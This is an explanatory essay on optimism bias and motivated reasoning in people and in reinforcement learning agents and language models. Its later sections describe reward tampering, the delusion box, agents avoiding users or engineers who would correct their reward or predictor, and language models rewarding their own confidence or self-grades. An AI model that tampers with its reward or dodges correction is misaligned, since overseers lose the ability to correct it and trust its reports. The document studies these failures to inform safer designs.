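### Learning more from good news than from bad

In the standard test of how people revise their beliefs, participants estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they see how often that misfortune happens to people like them, and later they estimate again. On average, people change their estimates more when the risk is lower than they thought than when it is higher.

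This is the unequal learning rule described earlier, which makes a learner too hopeful about a prize draw. If the statistic never changed, the bias would wear off once people had seen it often enough. Suppose a man puts his risk at 20%, reads that it is 30%, and closes only a third of the gap each time he reads it. After three readings, his estimate is 27%. The bias lasts longer when people see the evidence only once, or when the evidence varies.

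Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, gave 21 people this test twice, once after a placebo and once after L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine. With L-DOPA, 76% of them learned less from bad news, while the response to good news did not reliably change. The extra dopamine may fill in the brief dip that signals a disappointment. Sharot and colleagues did not measure dopamine during the test, so this is a guess, but Parkinson's patients who take such drugs also learn less from bad outcomes. The drug did not affect mood, so the more hopeful beliefs evidently brought little pleasure.

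Anxiety has the opposite effect. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told some participants they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, showed them the room and gave them difficult maths problems. Other participants expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. The bias disappeared in the group that expected the speech, although the speech had nothing to do with the risks in the test. People whose anxiety and skin conductance rose more also learned more from bad news. The researchers found the same pattern in firefighters on duty, whose stress varied naturally. We would expect this from Byrnes's account of worry.

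Critics argue that the bias in this test is a statistical artefact, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as bad news. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people get some illness, but puts her own risk at 20% because she is unusually fit. She then learns that the average is really 30%. This is good news, and if she still thinks she is healthier than average to the same degree, her estimate should fall to about 14%. But because 30% is higher than her original 20%, the usual scoring classes it as bad news and her sensible revision as a step in the wrong direction.

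Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot, who have both run many of these experiments, have defended the evidence for the bias several times. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014) found that people's prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in their beliefs about the population's risks, but the asymmetry in beliefs about themselves remained under different definitions of good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) found the asymmetry for pleasant events too. Good news raises the estimate for a pleasant event and lowers it for an unpleasant one, so a general tendency to revise numbers downwards can't explain both results.

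Burton and colleagues posed the strongest challenge by testing events that are neither good nor bad. They reported that people also revised their estimates more when one of these events was less likely than they had thought, which wishful thinking can't explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and ran their own version with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent. They found no bias, even when they left out the quarter of neutral trials that could be classified either way.

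However, they go too far in dismissing Burton and colleagues' data. In the pooled results, the bias was statistically significant on one of the four measures in their own table and narrowly missed significance on the other three. A small artefact may well exist, but it would not easily explain why the same people learned less from bad news after taking L-DOPA, since the scoring was the same on both days. The bias is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

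Forgetting bad news, which could also keep people optimistic, doesn't explain these results. Sharot and colleagues tested how well participants remembered the statistics, and the effect of L-DOPA remained after they controlled for memory. The drug slightly improved memory, but the improvement was reliable only for good news. Participants gave their second estimates about 15 minutes after their first, so the experiment can't show what people forget over months or years.

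### Creating the evidence

A person can also act in a way that produces good news about themselves. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, 38 students kept an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could bear, then did it again after exercising. Between the two trials, they heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with better health and a longer life. Some students heard that people with the healthy type can bear the cold for longer after exercise, while others heard that people with that type can bear it for less time.

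The students tended to change how long they kept an arm in cold water, in whichever direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart. Changing the time can't make anyone's heart healthier, so at most they were improving the evidence that their hearts were healthy. Only nine admitted that they had tried to change their time, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that they had healthy hearts.

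Suppose half of all students have healthy hearts, and 80% of them last longer after exercise, compared with 20% of the other students. A student who lasts longer without trying to can raise their estimated chance of having a healthy heart from 50% to 80%. But if students force themselves to last longer whether or not their hearts are healthy, lasting longer isn't evidence of a healthy heart, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Forcing themselves therefore reassures only students who don't notice they are doing it, which fits the answers of the students who denied trying. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since hearing that exercise dulls the cold could make the water feel less painful.

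The actor described in the first section could learn this trick without intending to deceive itself. Each extra second in the water seems to be a sign of good health, which raises the predicted value and strengthens the tendency to hold on.

### Umbrellas and unopened letters

Byrnes observes that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. If they are wrong, they soon get wet. The world model would learn from the rain anyway, but the discomfort also trains the habit of checking the bag. Mistaken political beliefs rarely have such direct consequences. Someone can be wrong about a tax policy for forty years without suffering any harm they could trace to the mistake.

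Unopened tax letters fall somewhere in between. Alexander mentions people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and dread checking, so their finances keep getting worse. Suppose a man has an even chance of owing 10 but believes the chance is only 20%, so he values his situation at −2. If he opens the letter, the value changes to −10 or 0, which averages −5, for an average error of −3. If he leaves it unopened, there is no error today. An actor that learns only from the next error will learn to leave it unopened.

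If his estimate were accurate, he would not have this reason to leave the letter shut. His optimism makes the letter unpleasant to open, so he leaves it shut and stays optimistic. The cycle ends when the tax office takes the money, but that may be years later, and by then he may not connect the loss with the letter.

Alexander suggests that reward partly trains the brain systems people use to think about taxes. It can't train them completely, or people could convince themselves they had paid, and no letter would change their minds. But even a small influence could teach someone not to check.

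A reader in Alexander's collection suggests that evolution may have found a crude remedy by making a possible lion more frightening than a definite one, so that checking is a relief even when the news is bad. The people who asked early whether they would hear an awful noise behaved in much this way. Byrnes recommends a gentler approach, in which people try to make being wrong less painful and take pride in being someone who looks for flaws in their own plans.

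### Why the bias persists

If self-deception leads people to ignore tax letters and warnings, why hasn't evolution removed it? One explanation is that hope makes people try harder. Garrett and colleagues cite evidence that optimism improves health and encourages people to explore and persist, which could outweigh the harm from some mistakes. Their finding that the bias disappears under threat makes this more plausible, because such a bias does less harm. But players in the factory game were also biased, even though effort couldn't have changed which factory they were in.

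An engineer who designs control systems makes a stronger claim in the comments on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay by AI safety researcher John Wentworth. A good thermostat in effect predicts that the room will reach the set temperature and acts to make this true. In the same way, the engineer argues, people can't try to win without expecting to win. Another commenter convincingly replies that to choose between actions, a system has to predict what would happen after each one, which it can't do if it always predicts success. The engineer also advises aiming for the best possible chance of winning, which weakens the claim because someone can do that while expecting to lose.

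A second explanation, which Alexander attributes to the biologist Robert Trivers, is that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others. Someone who believes a self-serving story tells it more convincingly. Wentworth describes a man who promises to pick up his partner at six, stays two hours longer in an interesting conversation, and persuades himself that this was reasonable. He will then find it easier to persuade his partner.

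Wentworth's other examples don't fit the theory that self-deception helps people persuade others. Someone playing a computer game alone at ten at night decides that this is a bad moment to stop and that half an hour less sleep won't matter, though there is nobody to persuade. People also invent excuses when an apology would obviously work better. Alexander objects that the theory explains why self-deception might be useful but not how the brain does it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and it is hard to see how a few changes to them could specify a whole new way of handling evidence, whereas the brain already had reinforcement learning.

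*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a mechanism compatible with Trivers's theory. The brain first estimates the probability of each hypothesis from the evidence. It then unconsciously adopts the belief with the highest expected value, using those probabilities to weight what holding each belief is worth if it is true and if it is false. Suppose an oil executive's brain puts the chance that climate change is real at 70%. Believing in climate change is worth 2 to the executive either way, while believing it is a hoax is worth 8 if that is right and 0 if it is wrong. The hoax belief scores 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than 2, so the executive sincerely believes in the hoax. The brain still holds the accurate estimate, but the executive doesn't consciously believe it. Like other theories that assign values to beliefs, this one can fit almost any belief.

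The third explanation is that self-deception is a purposeless side effect of how people plan. In Wentworth's version, people have two planners. The older one is short-sighted and searches for anything that will feel good soon. The newer one takes into account the long term and what other people will say. The older planner still tries different outputs until something works, but some of those outputs are now thoughts that affect the newer planner. For example, the thought "This isn't a natural stopping point" keeps someone playing a game. Wentworth thinks this is a fault that evolution hasn't had time to fix.

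Byrnes replied that there may be no practical way to plan without this fault, which would explain why evolution didn't remove self-deception. A brain that searches for thoughts that seem good will discover that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. He expects capable machines to have the same fault.

Evidence from other animals could help decide between the two accounts. Wentworth's account implies that self-deception is recent and mostly human, whereas Byrnes would expect it in any mammal that plans. Byrnes doubts that anyone could tell whether a mouse was deceiving itself. But Sharot and colleagues cite evidence of optimistic bias in other species, and the pigeons described earlier kept overvaluing an option that usually gave them nothing. Although neither is quite the same as making excuses, both suggest that a bias towards good news is older than human planning.

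Treating the bias as a side effect also best explains why it is strongest where feedback is slow. Byrnes accepts that persuading others may still have made it stronger in humans. One commenter found a gap in Wentworth's version, since a gambler who overrates a lottery ticket gets no short-term benefit unless the belief itself counts as one. It does count for a learner driven by prediction errors, because imagining a win briefly raises the predicted value, and that rise is enough to strengthen the habit of imagining it.

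## Which reinforcement learning algorithms are under the same pressure

Byrnes expects capable machines to avoid unpleasant possibilities much as people do. Whether a particular machine comes to overestimate reward depends on its design. Its critic, actor and world model can each go wrong in a different way, often for reasons unrelated to a preference for good news.

### What the critic's update can change

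The critic's standard update moves V(now) towards the target r + γV(next). It treats this target as a fixed number, even though V(next) is also the critic's own prediction. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) describes this as updating a prediction "without differentiating through that target", and engineers call the method *semi-gradient*. The update changes only the earlier prediction, lowering it after bad news and raising it after good news, so the same good news produces a smaller error next time. To get more positive errors, a critic would have to raise V(next) and lower V(now), and nothing in the standard update pushes it to do that.

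*Residual-gradient* methods, which Leemon Baird introduced in 1995, shrink the error by adjusting both predictions:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V(next) ← V(next) − αγδ

The earlier draw has an even chance of a prize worth 10, so waiting for the letter is worth 5, ignoring discounting. A losing letter lowers the value from 5 to 0, an error of −5. With α at 0.1, the standard update lowers the value of waiting for the letter to 4.5. The residual-gradient update does the same, but it also raises the value of holding a losing letter from 0 to 0.5. After many draws, its values are 2.5 for a losing letter and 7.5 for a winning one. These values split each error across two steps, so the squared errors add up to 12.5 per draw instead of the 25 that correct values would give.

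This is close to distorting a prediction for comfort. A learner holding a losing letter would turn down a guaranteed reward of 1, because it values the letter at 2.5. But it also undervalues winning letters by the same amount, so its predictions are too close together rather than too hopeful.

The flattening happens because the method tries to shrink every error, including those due to luck. To shrink only the average error, the learner needs two independent samples of what comes next, and experience usually provides only one. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes this double sampling problem and avoids it by checking a language model's predictions over a whole answer instead of step by step. In a simulator, a learner can go back a step and draw a second sample. That doesn't help if the random draw took place before the letter went out, because going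 back a step brings the same letter.

Most well-known successes of deep reinforcement learning use the standard update, although *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that residual-gradient methods have better convergence guarantees.

The standard update can still change V(next) by accident. *Dual RL* (2023) points out that an update changes the network's parameters, and the next target depends on the same parameters. Suppose a network gives one situation a value of w and the following situation a value of 2w, although neither leads to any reward. If w is 10 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. The update therefore raises w, which raises the target even more. If the learner trains only on this step, the values grow without limit, but they stop growing if it also learns what follows the second situation. If w had started below zero, the values would have fallen instead,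 so the growth is a side effect of the shared parameters rather than a preference for high values.

### Picking what the critic overrates

The actor is under more pressure to be too optimistic, because it picks the actions with the highest estimated values, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two is +1 in three of the four possible combinations and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

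The overestimate can grow as it passes back through a series of choices. Q-learning values a situation by the highest estimate among its actions, so the overestimate of 0.5 becomes part of the target for the previous choice. If γ is 0.9 and the estimates at that previous choice have new errors of the same size, the highest one averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95. One choice earlier it averages 1.36, and in a long series it approaches 5, even though no action leads to any reward.

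How much this matters depends on the kind of critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO and A2C among the algorithms whose critic values situations, and DDPG, TD3 and SAC among those whose critic values each possible action. PPO's actor gets credit for actions it has taken, whereas DDPG's moves towards whichever actions the critic currently rates highest, including some the actor has never tried. An inaccurate critic biases both kinds of actor, but one like DDPG's can find and exploit the critic's mistakes more directly.

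*CARE-VI* (2026) cites many remedies, going back to Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning in 2010. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, and uses one to choose an action and the other to value it. In the example with two actions, this lowers the average from 0.5 to 0, because the second set's errors had no influence on the choice. TD3, from 2018, uses the lower of two estimates of the chosen action. If one of the two sets of estimates guides the choice, the average in the same example is −0.25, so the learner slightly underestimates the value. Other methods take the lowest of several estimates, average estimates over time, or predict a range of possible totals and discard the highest ones.

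Engineers still need to correct for overestimation. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), removing the step that discards the highest predictions made performance substantially worse. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to uncertainty in the targets and controls it by lowering each target according to its uncertainty. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable samples to keep noise in the targets from building up into systematic overestimation.

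*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans a few steps ahead with a world model and uses its critic to estimate the value of everything after that. The overestimation was worse when the agent controlled a simulated humanoid with many joints, and it often failed to learn good behaviour there. It does well on some other tasks despite overestimating.

Critics can also underestimate value. *Dream-MPC* (2026) took the critic from a TD-MPC2 agent trained without planning and tested it on the behaviour of a much better agent, which had learned to make a simulated dog run. The critic greatly underestimated how well the better agent would do, and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A critic trained with planning underestimated by much less.

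These results are compatible, because an actor tries the actions its critic overrates and avoids those it underrates. If the system keeps learning from new experience, outcomes worse than predicted correct the overestimates, while the underestimates can last indefinitely. A system that trains only on stored data never gets this correction, so its overestimates are more likely to last.

### Plans that work only in the model

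A planner can exploit mistakes in its world model too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this as a reversal of values, in which one way of behaving has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. It traces the phrase "model exploitation" to papers from 2018 and 2019. One remedy, MOReL, treats poorly modelled parts of the world as dead ends, so plans can't rely on reward from them.

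*Second Thoughts* (2026) warns that searching many alternatives can favour the model's mistakes. Its method uses the model to predict the results of several different plans, then repeats the prediction several times for the actor's own plan. If results vary no more between different plans than between repeats of the same plan, the variation is probably noise. The planner gets a bonus for exploring where the choice of plan seems to affect results more than noise does. The method matched or beat the strongest alternative tested on 15 of 18 simulated control tasks.

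Planning with a learned model can fail for reasons unrelated to optimism. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that received only the starting scene and then relied on its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and in 36% when it predicted thirty. Letting it observe the real outcome and replan after every step raised the five-step success rate only to 30%. If accumulated prediction errors had been the main problem, replanning should have helped more. A planner that predicts only five steps ahead also has trouble telling which plan leads to a distant target.

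Other failures could make the future look better than it is. For example, an imagined drive looks safer if an obstacle drops out of it. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) trained a detector to find obstacles from a driving model's internal state, and applied it to states the model had only imagined. The main weakness was in how the model imagined the next state, rather than in how it represented the road it had just seen. But the detector had trained only on observed states, so some failures to find obstacles in imagined states may be the detector's fault. The agent avoided obstacles in all 28 trials, but only with their true coordinates supplied.

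A planner may also aim for something that can't happen. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that generate possible future states and then try to reach them. For example, an agent in a maze might try to reach a state in which it has the treasure, even though the treasure is behind a wall with no door. Zhao and colleagues added a separate component that learns from experience which targets the agent can reach, and rejects the others. With this component, the agents pursued impossible targets far less often. It plays a role similar to Brunnermeier and Parker's assumption that nobody can believe in something impossible.

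A model that gets no reward can still become certain that it will win a prize. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model then has to choose without knowing. Whichever box it picks, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, because the expert's choice always matched the prize's location in the records. Its real chance of winning is 50%. The students who kept an arm in cold water made a similar mistake, but they had a reason to want their conclusion. The model had no such reason, and it would have been just as certain of a frog if the expert had always chosen frogs. To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its choice as its own action, which is not evidence of where the prize is.

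### Editing the predictor

Some future agents may be able to change their own predictions directly. Suppose an agent correctly expects a total reward of 10. It finds an edit that would make its predictor output 100 from then on but cut its real reward to 2. Whether it makes the edit depends on how it scores its options. The table assumes that γ is 0.9, that no reward arrives at the moment of the edit, and that later experience can't correct the altered predictor.

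| What the agent uses as a score | Without the edit | With the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward that its present predictor expects | 10 | 2 | Refuse |
| Output of its predictor afterwards | 10 | 100 | Accept |
| Next prediction error only | 0 | 80 | Accept |
| Discounted sum of all prediction errors | 0 | −8 | Refuse |

A planner that uses its present predictor to evaluate the edit predicts a loss of 8 units of reward. A designer could accidentally build one that uses its future predictor instead, for instance by scoring each plan by the predictor's output when the plan is finished.

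The simple actor in the third row wouldn't work out that the edit was available, and it has no error to learn from until it has tried the edit, which is the point of Turner's argument about reward. But if it tried the edit by chance, the error of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 would strongly reinforce whatever it had just done. In the last row, later negative errors cancel this gain because the errors telescope. If the agent stopped adding up errors after ten steps, the sum would still include 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about 35, of false value, and the agent would accept the edit.

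In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse a closely related choice, in which an agent can change the program that calculates its reward. In their example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its makers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

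An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed remedy, in which the agent judges future events by its present reward program. The agent then has no reason to flip the switches, but it may still avoid the user. If it foresees that a corrected program would make it stop collecting rocks, it protects the program it has. If it plans as though it will always follow its present program, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally plan this way, while some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of what it will actually do next, may account for future changes to the program.

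They reach similar conclusions about an agent that can alter its world model. If its reward depends on its beliefs, an agent that foresees how altering the model would affect its later choices may want to keep the model as it is. An agent that ignores this effect has no reason to influence the model either way.

Judging by the present predictor prevents this sort of self-deception, but it can also lead an agent to resist correction of a predictor that is already too optimistic. Suppose an agent rates one plan at 20 when it is worth 3, and correctly rates another at 10. If engineers corrected its predictor, it would switch to the second plan and gain 7. But by its present predictor, it would lose 10 by switching, so it has a reason to avoid the engineers. It would accept the correction if it treated the engineers' knowledge as evidence, because it would then lower its estimate of the first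 plan.

The conclusions of Everitt and colleagues depend on several assumptions, including that nothing outside the agent responds directly to its reward program or its model. If others could read the program, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The analysis also covers only what an agent has reason to plan, so it doesn't rule out the simple actor's accident.

### The delusion box

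An agent can change what reaches its senses without changing its predictor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that runs any program the agent gives it and can replace whatever the agent would have seen. They consider four idealised agents that plan perfectly and differ only in what they seek.

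The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it uses the box by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent programs the box to show that the goal has been reached, and the prediction-seeking agent programs it to show something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box would stop it from learning about the complicated world outside. Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these conclusions rather than fully prove them, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes.

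Accurate predictions don't protect an agent from the box. The reward-seeking agent correctly predicts that it will receive a reward of 1 at every step. No later disappointment cancels the gain, because the box changes r itself, not the learner's estimate of it. The prediction-seeking agent also shows that rewarding a learner for accuracy is a poor remedy for wishful thinking, since the learner can become accurate by making its world more predictable.

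Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a person on drugs, but point out that the agent can stay alert to danger, because the box needs to replace only the reward part of what the agent observes. If something could damage its code, the agent has a strong reason to stay alert, and under simple conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

Bill Hibbard proposed basing an agent's reward on its model of the world instead of on its latest observation. In the diamond example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. Rewarding it for seeing diamonds would encourage this, but rewarding it for believing that there are diamonds in the goal area would not, because its model of the world includes the tape. Hibbard's plan depends on the agent having an accurate model, but in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based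 Utility Functions* he replies that an agent without one would have much simpler problems. For example, it could shoot itself by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

Rewarding beliefs in this way is close to what Bromberg-Martin and Sharot think the brain does, so the rule for turning beliefs into reward needs care. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a diamond is in the goal area, and it can look to find out. If its reward is 10 times the probability it assigns to success, its expected reward is 5 whether or not it looks. If it gets 10 unless it is sure of failure, it expects 10 without looking and 5 if it looks, so it doesn't look. If it gets 10 only when it is sure of success, it expects 0 without looking and 5 if it looks, so it looks. Everitt and colleagues favour something like the last rule, under which the agent must produce clear evidence that it has done the task.

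### Influencing what counts as reward

Designers often can't write down the reward they want, so they build agents that learn it from people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show what can happen when an agent pursues a reward while still learning what it is. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who should become a banker gets a reward of 10 for doing so, while a child who should become a doctor gets only 1.

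In the simulation, the agent moves around a small grid. It starts with money just above it, a stethoscope just below, its father one square to the left and its mother two squares to the right. Each move lowers its reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent has learned this from repeated runs. It should go straight to the stethoscope, for a reward of 0.9. Instead it goes straight to the money without asking. It calculates its reward as 4.9, since it assigns a 50% chance that money is what counts, but its true reward is −0.1. Like the man with the unopened tax letter, the agent avoids a question because of the answer. The man misjudged his chances, but the agent can predict the answer perfectly. It still avoids asking because its reward depends on whether it has actually asked.

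The same flaw can make the agent ask a question when it already knows the answer. When the mother would always say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to its mother to ask and then goes back for the money. This earns 9.5, compared with 9.9 for going straight to the money.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function stays the same whatever the agent does, much as news leaves calibrated predictions unchanged on average.

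An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the reward if the *other* side wins instead. It is still equally likely to end up with a reward for a white win or for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

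Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a process that the agent can't influence, in which the right reward depends only on facts that its actions don't change. They suggest telling the agent to pursue the reward that someone would have written down if it had never been switched on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the note about what the person would have written. In the simulation, the corresponding agent pursued whatever its mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, and it didn't dodge questions or ask pointless ones.

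The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that uses the remedy may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the imagined case.

### Agents that direct their own thinking

All these safeguards concern what an agent does to its predictor, senses or reward. An agent that also chooses its own thoughts could mislead itself without changing any of them. Byrnes argues that if a system can use its full intelligence and motivation to steer its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its desires will affect which possibilities it examines, and it will have at least some motivated reasoning. Designers of capable AI face a dilemma, he argues, because he doubts that a system without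 this ability will ever do innovative science at a human level. He gives GPT-4 as an example of such a system and calls the argument "pretty watertight".

Some systems could fall between his two cases. Language models trained to reason at length now choose which approach to try and when to give up on it, although they don't usually choose what to train on. They could therefore have part of the human problem.

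The argument also assumes that an agent judges a thought by how pleasant its contents are. A designer could instead have it judge a thought by how much it improves later decisions. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of a flaw that would reduce the agent's reward by 50. Looking for the flaw reduces the reward by 1, and repairing it in time reduces it by another 5. The expected loss is 10 if the agent doesn't look and 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 if it does. An agent that counts the avoided loss will look, however unpleasant it is to think about failure. Byrnes would probably reply that the agent can't calculate the worth of every thought before having it, and must rely on learned estimates. Those estimates will have errors, and if the agent learns mainly from what happens just after each thought, the errors will tend to favour comfortable thoughts. This makes some motivated reasoning plausible, but gives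 little indication of how much to expect.

Byrnes thinks the problem may not matter much. He expects a sufficiently smart AI to see, as people do, that accurate beliefs are useful, and to learn habits that correct for its biases. But people can learn such habits too, and they still avoid bad news, for example by leaving tax letters unopened. An agent that is already too hopeful may also see little need to check its beliefs.

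Machines have an advantage over people here, because engineers can run the same agent through thousands of situations with known outcomes and train it on how accurate its predictions are. That would give the agent prompt feedback on questions a person might get wrong for decades, but only where someone knows the answer.

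## Language models rewarded for their own confidence or changes of belief

Some researchers have used a language model's own predictions as the reward when nobody knows the right answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving a probability to every token that could come next. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The reward normally comes from outside the model, from a program that checks the answer, people who rate it, or a separate model trained on such ratings. If the reward is the model's own confidence, the reward can rise just because the model has become surer. These methods are the closest test so far of what an artificial learner does when its beliefs are themselves rewarding, as Bromberg-Martin and Sharot think some beliefs are for people.

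Most of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets credit according to how its reward r compares with the others:

credit = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. If one answer in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer receives a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one receives −0.58. Training makes answers with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

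### Confidence in an answer

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty:

r = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two such sets are. With only two possible tokens, the reward would be 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1. The reward does not depend on whether the likelier token is right. The hope is that models tend to be less confident when a question is too hard for them, so more confident reasoning will usually be better.

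At first this seemed to work. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems without giving it the answers. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 67% to 79%, compared with 83% for a copy trained with the right answers. On a programming test its score rose from 9% to 15%, while the copy trained with answers did not improve.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models, including Qwen2.5-3B, on the same training problems using self-certainty and two similar rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, in some cases below its starting level. To investigate the early gain, they also counted Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on a 500-problem test, including those that the usual scoring rejects because of their format.

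| Updates | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain came from presenting answers properly, and the model solved no more problems than before. Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but the entries in their table add up to 261, so the decline was probably smaller than they report. They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became less than half as common in Qwen2.5-3B's answers within 40 updates of training on self-certainty. A model that reconsiders less is more certain of its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. Byrnes's engineer, who finds an excuse to stop looking for flaws, becomes overconfident in a similar way.

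One model that had already trained on a great deal of mathematics kept improving while others declined, presumably because its confident answers were more often right. It is less clear why Zhao and colleagues saw stable training when Zhang and colleagues saw an early decline, since their set-ups were nearly the same.

### Agreement among answers

A model can also show its confidence by giving the same answer repeatedly. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct:

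r = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Researchers trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then gave them the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Trained models could do better than a majority vote of the original model's answers, although such votes had supplied the first rewards. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

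The average reward is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so a model can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. If the most common answer starts with a 40% share and each round of training doubles its odds, its share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training therefore helps a model that is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, but harms one that is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the second case, in which a popular wrong answer becomes more common with each round unless an outside tool checks it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the right answer holds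 the majority.

In the most thorough study of these rewards, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a group including several of the inventors of TTRL trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. Rewarding agreement at first worked as well as rewarding right answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings of five such rewards, including self-certainty, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 updates.

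Some of the rewards failed in ways that had little to do with belief. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Five tokens at 90% each give 59% and ten give 35%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

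To see what the training changed, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right and only made the model surer of it. How long a model lasted before collapsing also predicted how much it would gain from ordinary training with right answers, which suggests that these rewards depend on how good the model's judgement already is.

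Training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse within 600 updates, but training on only 32 or 128 did not. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers but still improved on other competition problems. They suggest that its growing tendency to give its most common answer carried over to problems where that answer was right. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that the reward is accurate.

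### Grades the model gives itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), the model writes an answer and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward:

r = g

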